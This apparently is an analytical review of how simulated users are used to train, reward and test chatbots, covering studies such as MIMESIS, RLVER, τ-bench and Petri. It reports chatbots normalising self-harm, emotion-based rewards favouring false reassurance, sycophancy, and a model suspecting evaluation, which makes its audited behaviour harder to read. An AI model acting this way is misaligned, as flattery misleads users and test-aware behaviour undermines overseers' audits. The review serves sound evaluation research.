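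All 12 models in MindEval averaged below 4 out of 6, and they did worse when conversations grew from 20 to 40 turns or when patients had severe symptoms. One psychologist thought most of the chatbots fostered dependency by supplying every solution themselves. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the AI judge found a high potential for harm in half of the conversations because the chatbot never properly checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used simulated users to test the companion app Replika, which often mirrored or normalised what they said about self-harm, drug use and restricting food.

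### A safeguard with real users

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers. Like EmoGuard, Ash's safeguard is separate from the chatbot, but it is a classifier that checks for signs of suicide or self-harm and does not coach the chatbot. An AI judge searched for cases the classifier had missed, and clinicians confirmed 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them without the classifier's help.

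Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in all of them. With so few cases, this check could easily have missed an occasional failure.

One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to doing it. The classifier missed messages written only in the code. A researcher inventing test patients would be unlikely to think of that, so it is worth auditing real conversations too. But the audit checked only whether users received crisis resources, not whether they felt better afterwards or came to depend on the chatbot. EmoEval's before-and-after questionnaires would be more useful for measuring those outcomes if real users answered them.

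## How well simulated users stand in for real ones

A simulated user can talk to a chatbot during training, supply the reward, or take a real person's place in tests before release, and each use needs its own evidence. EmoEval used its simulated patients only for testing, while Williams and colleagues used their easily led simulated users as both conversation partners and raters.

| Job | What the simulator has to get right | Evidence that it does |
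|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | The range of things people write, including vague and changing requests | The trained chatbot does better with real people |
| Source of reward | Which replies are good for the user, even when the user would be fooled | Its ratings match how things turned out, and still do after training |
| Test subject | How often the chatbot fails, and with whom | Failure rates match those in real use |

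Realism is useful in a simulated conversation partner or test subject, but it can be a fault in a simulated rater, because a perfect copy of a real user would like flattery as much as the real user does.

### Why assistants make poor users

Most developers simulate a user by prompting an assistant to play one. Assistants have learned to write clear, complete and cooperative messages, while real users often leave things out or change their minds. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict the human side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT, given a short description of what each person wanted.

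In one test by Naous and colleagues, the assistant failed to answer a question and offered to help with something else. GPT-4o, playing the user, stuck to its question 71% of the time, and UserLM-8b did so 95% of the time. In another test, the assistant asked the user to supply the answer, and GPT-4o reverted to its usual role and tried to answer in 61% of cases. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on both tests, so a more capable assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. Naous and colleagues suspect that sycophancy makes assistants easy to divert. If so, a simulated rater built from an assistant may share the sycophancy that developers are trying to train out of the chatbot.

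GPT-4o scored 74.6% on short programming and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic, but they had no results with human users for the same tasks. UserLM-8b also added requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, so the score may have been lower simply because the tasks became harder.

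*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators as customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of the GPT-4o simulator's, and the simulator was polite about three times as often. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

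A simulator that is harder to deal with than real users is not necessarily more like them. The agent was less successful with UserLM-8b than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's trouble following complex instructions. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. On their 100-point index of resemblance to people, UserLM-8b scored 62 and GPT-4o scored 71, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with one another.

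### How MIMESIS learns to be a user

The most ambitious recent simulator is MIMESIS, which Phan, Huynh and colleagues developed at Meta and described in *MIMESIS* (October 2026). It has versions with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, both trained in three stages.

1. The model learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples.
2. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. From these it learned to write a private thought before each public message.
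3. Reinforcement learning followed on 24 tasks, one of which taught it 13 kinds of difficult behaviour. The researchers had used GPT-5.6 to find these in the 2,155 conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated.

In the difficult-behaviour task, the simulator played a customer, and an AI judge scored the conversation. The reward was

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

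where $e$ measures whether the assigned behaviour appeared, $p$ whether it came at a suitable moment, $n$ whether it seemed natural, and $c$ whether it fitted the facts of the case. The reward was halved if the simulator described the behaviour instead of showing it. Consistency with the facts has only a tenth of the weight, so a simulated customer could earn a high reward while getting some details of its own case wrong.

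The self-reported thoughts make a simulated user a much better conversation partner, because ordinary chat logs do not show when a polite user was privately disappointed. But people can report only what they noticed. A traveller who believed a false booking confirmation would report being satisfied, and a simulator trained on that report should report satisfaction too. It would simulate the traveller realistically but would not help as a rater meant to catch the lie.

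The list of difficult behaviours also leaves out users who are lonely, easily led or grateful for bad advice. It consists almost entirely of behaviours that make a user hard to please, such as impatience, late changes to a request, contradictions and insults. Only one, stating a false premise, has much to do with sycophancy.

### How researchers score realism

Phan and colleagues compared MIMESIS with leading general-purpose models on four tests.

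| Test | What it measures | MIMESIS | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL | Success on 23 sets of simulation tasks | 65.7 | 64.9 |
| RealUserSim | Match with real users' style, knowledge, flow and pacing | 94.0 | 80.6 |
| τ-bench index | Match with real customers' behaviour and the agent's success | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| Turing distance (lower is better) | How easily an AI judge tells simulated conversations from human ones | 38.7 | 42.3 |

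*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOUL, a set of ten tasks that covers much more than chatting to an assistant. The tasks include following who believes what in a story and predicting a fictional character's choices. On the conversational part alone, MIMESIS scored 75.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.4. But MIMESIS had trained on SOUL tasks with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and GPT-5.5 also judged parts of the final test, so some of MIMESIS's lead may come from learning what GPT-5.5 scores highly. The RealUserSim result is more convincing because RealUserSim was not one of the reinforcement learning tasks.

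Turing distance is the gap between the judge's accuracy and the 50% it would get by guessing. A distance of 38.7 means the judge was right about 89% of the time, so even MIMESIS is easy for another model to recognise.

MIMESIS also seemed to be about as difficult to serve as real people. Across levels of difficulty, the agent's success rates with MIMESIS differed from the rates with people by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 points when GPT-5.5 simulated the users. But the overall success rate with people in this comparison is 63.6%, exactly the figure that Zhou and colleagues reported for an agent based on GPT-5.2, while Phan and colleagues describe their agent as GPT-5.5. If Phan and colleagues reused the older results, the comparison is unfair, because the newer agent would probably do better with people too. A simulator that matched the 63.6% rate would then be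 harder to serve than real customers.

### Whether the trained chatbots do better with people

Phan and colleagues next trained agents with MIMESIS as the conversation partner and tested them in eight environments with nine other simulated users. These agents averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they did better with all nine simulated users. This shows that what they learned carries over to unfamiliar simulators. But all nine were language models, so it does not show that the agents would do better with people.

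In a further experiment, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thought and next message, then wrote a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training gave extra weight to the words in the original reply that the note made the agent more likely to write. The average rose to 31.1. Because this method also uses the simulated user as a source of feedback, the coach might well recommend more flattery if the user's private thoughts showed that it enjoyed it.

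Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and tested them with people. Separate AI judges supplied the reward, so the copies differed only in which simulated user they were trained with. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

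| Assistant | Compared with | Share of choices it won |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages | The original assistant | 58.1% |
| Practised with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages | Practised with a role-playing model | 57.3% |
| Practised with a role-playing model | The original assistant | 50.6% |

After the assistant practiced with the role-playing model, its score with that model rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked it no better than the original assistant. On a separate benchmark, a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, while a larger role-playing simulator made no significant difference.

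This is the best evidence that a simulated user can be a useful conversation partner, and it supports the approach behind MIMESIS. But the assistant had only 3 billion parameters, and the study covered only writing. It also measured improvement by people's preferences, so flattery would count as an improvement. Fine-tuned simulators were among the least realistic customers in the study by Zhou and colleagues, so a simulator that works well for open-ended writing may be a poor choice for a task with strict instructions.

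### A simulated user's mood as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used the simulated user as the source of reward. Each one has a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply, the model playing the user works out how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes its next message. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward is

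$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

where $e_T$ is the final emotion score.

The researchers call this reward "verifiable" because the score follows from explicit reasoning steps rather than from an opaque reward model. This is a much weaker sense of the word than in mathematics, because one can inspect the steps that produced the simulated user's mood but cannot check whether a real person would feel the same.

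Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2. The benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training did, and by default the same language model played the user in both. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning that model's quirks. The score rose less in casual conversation, from 37.8 to 62.1.

The method rewards comfort over honesty whenever comfort leaves the simulated user happier. Suppose someone has put their savings into a business that cannot work. If false reassurance would leave their mood at 85 and a tactful warning would leave it at 70, the reassurance earns 0.15 more reward. A developer could use the hidden intentions to create users who want honest advice, but the reward includes no check on whether the chatbot told the truth, so honesty is rewarded only as far as the simulated user appreciates it.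 The chatbot's instructions also set it the goal of improving a friend's mood or becoming closer to them.

On the benchmark's leaderboard, a version of GPT-4o labelled 0326 came second with 79.9, far ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 62.7. This appears to be the late-March version that OpenAI restored in the April 2025 rollback, and that version was itself sycophantic. The benchmark evidently did not penalise its sycophancy much, which gives some reason for concern, though one model's score proves little.

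The evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy is stronger. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites. The share of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when users stated a false belief, and 11.9 points higher when users said they were sad. Two models trained on cold rewrites of the same replies showed no comparable drop in accuracy.

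Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed in most of the warm models, so the trained RLVER model could have the same problem even though it largely kept its ability in mathematics and coding. Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning rather than an emotion reward, so their results are only indirect evidence about RLVER. A direct test would be to ask the RLVER model their false-belief questions before and after training.

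Measuring the user's mood after a simulated outcome, as in hindsight simulation, would also help, provided the simulation predicted that the business would fail.

### How closely AI judges match people

A model that supplies rewards or scores a test also has to judge replies. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, March 2026) compared AI and human judgements of empathy. In the study, 968 people tried to comfort a language model playing someone with a personal or workplace problem. AI judges scored what they wrote on six criteria, such as validating emotions and avoiding unsolicited advice. Then 150 other people compared pairs of these conversations and chose the more empathic one in each.

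The human ranking of 150 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a ranking based on the AI's pairwise choices, where 1 would mean an identical order, and 0.75 with the AI's scores on the six criteria. This is close agreement, but the researchers had sampled conversations evenly from the worst to the best, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

People agreed with the AI scores much less often when the scores were close. They chose the higher-scored conversation only 51% of the time when the gap was one point, compared with 73% when it was five and 93% when it was ten. One point is a small difference, since initial scores ranged from −11 to 12, but training often depends on small differences between drafts of the same reply. People wrote the messages in this study. When Kumar and colleagues had language models do the comforting instead, the replies were much more alike,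 so close scores would probably be more common when an AI judge is used to train a chatbot.

Judges can also be too generous. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the customer service agent as more human-like than people did, by about half the length of the scale. Preference training depends only on the differences between scores, so this generosity does harm only if it is greater for some kinds of reply, such as flattering ones.

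Better agreement with raters does not help where the raters are wrong. Let $a$ be the correlation between the AI judge and human raters, and $b$ the correlation between those raters and real benefit to the user. The correlation between the judge and real benefit can then be anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If $a$ is 0.85 and $b$ is 0.6, the judge's correlation with benefit can be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.93. Agreement with raters is therefore weak evidence that the judge favours replies that help people. If the judge matched the raters perfectly, its correlation with benefit would be 0.6, the same as theirs, because it would make all of their mistakes.

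None of the six criteria in the empathy study measures whether the comforting message is true. In τ-bench, participants considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the check being strict and rejecting some valid solutions. But the participants, as customers, could not see the company's database, so some may have been satisfied with a change the agent never made. Giving the judge access to the database, or to the outcome of the advice, would be more useful than making it agree more closely with people who lack this information.

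### Testing a chatbot on simulated users

Before a release, developers can use simulated users to find failures or, with much more difficulty, to estimate how common they are. A simulated user does not need to be typical to reveal a failure, since one believable conversation in which a chatbot encourages a delusion shows that it can happen.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested such estimates on the retail tasks in τ-bench. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then had people in four countries do 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. If $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the agent's success rates with human and simulated users at level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations, the calibration error is

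$$\sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|$$

For participants in the United States it was 15.1 percentage points.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The errors went in both directions. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated users, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time with simulated users. The first gap may be partly luck, because the researchers measured difficulty with five runs per task, and a task with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five runs 17% of the time. Luck is less likely to explain the second gap, since success rates on those tasks should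 tend to rise toward the benchmark's average of about 68% when the tasks are repeated.

Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each type and attributed 49% of the failures with simulated users to the agent alone, compared with 24% of the failures with people. A developer who relied on simulation might therefore miss the misunderstandings that cause most real failures.

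These results cover one agent, based on GPT-4o, and simulators much older than MIMESIS. The calibration results for MIMESIS are better, but they come from a mostly English-speaking American group and do not show whether its errors are equally small across dialects.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is designed to find failures. An auditor model receives a description of a scenario, then plays the user and any software the chatbot tries to use. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A second model reads the conversation and scores it for problems such as sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

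In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 for both of these problems in its automated audits. It also had the new models continue older real conversations in which Claude might already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5%, and Haiku 4.5 37%. The two sets of results are compatible, because changing direction partway through a conversation is harder than starting well. But they show that a chatbot can do well with a simulated user and still do badly in a situation that arises with real ones.

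### Chatbots that suspect a test

A test is also misleading if the chatbot behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it or act on it, but its good behaviour in an audit is harder to interpret.

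The writing could be one clue that a user is simulated. An AI-text detector used by Naous and colleagues put the average likelihood that a message was human-written at 0–3% for role-playing assistants, 80% for UserLM-8b and 90% for real people. People may not notice the difference. In the empathy study, 91% of participants found the simulated troubles realistic, although the same detector identified every sampled text from the simulated partner as AI-generated.

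More natural simulated users would give the chatbot one less clue that it is being tested, but an unlikely scenario or an imitation software tool could still reveal the test. Having the chatbot continue real conversations avoids the need for a simulated user, but tests only a single reply. To check whether suspecting a test changes the chatbot's behaviour, a developer could compare audits with similar real conversations after release. More frequent flattery in the real conversations would be a warning sign, though the use of simulated users in the audits might also explain the difference.
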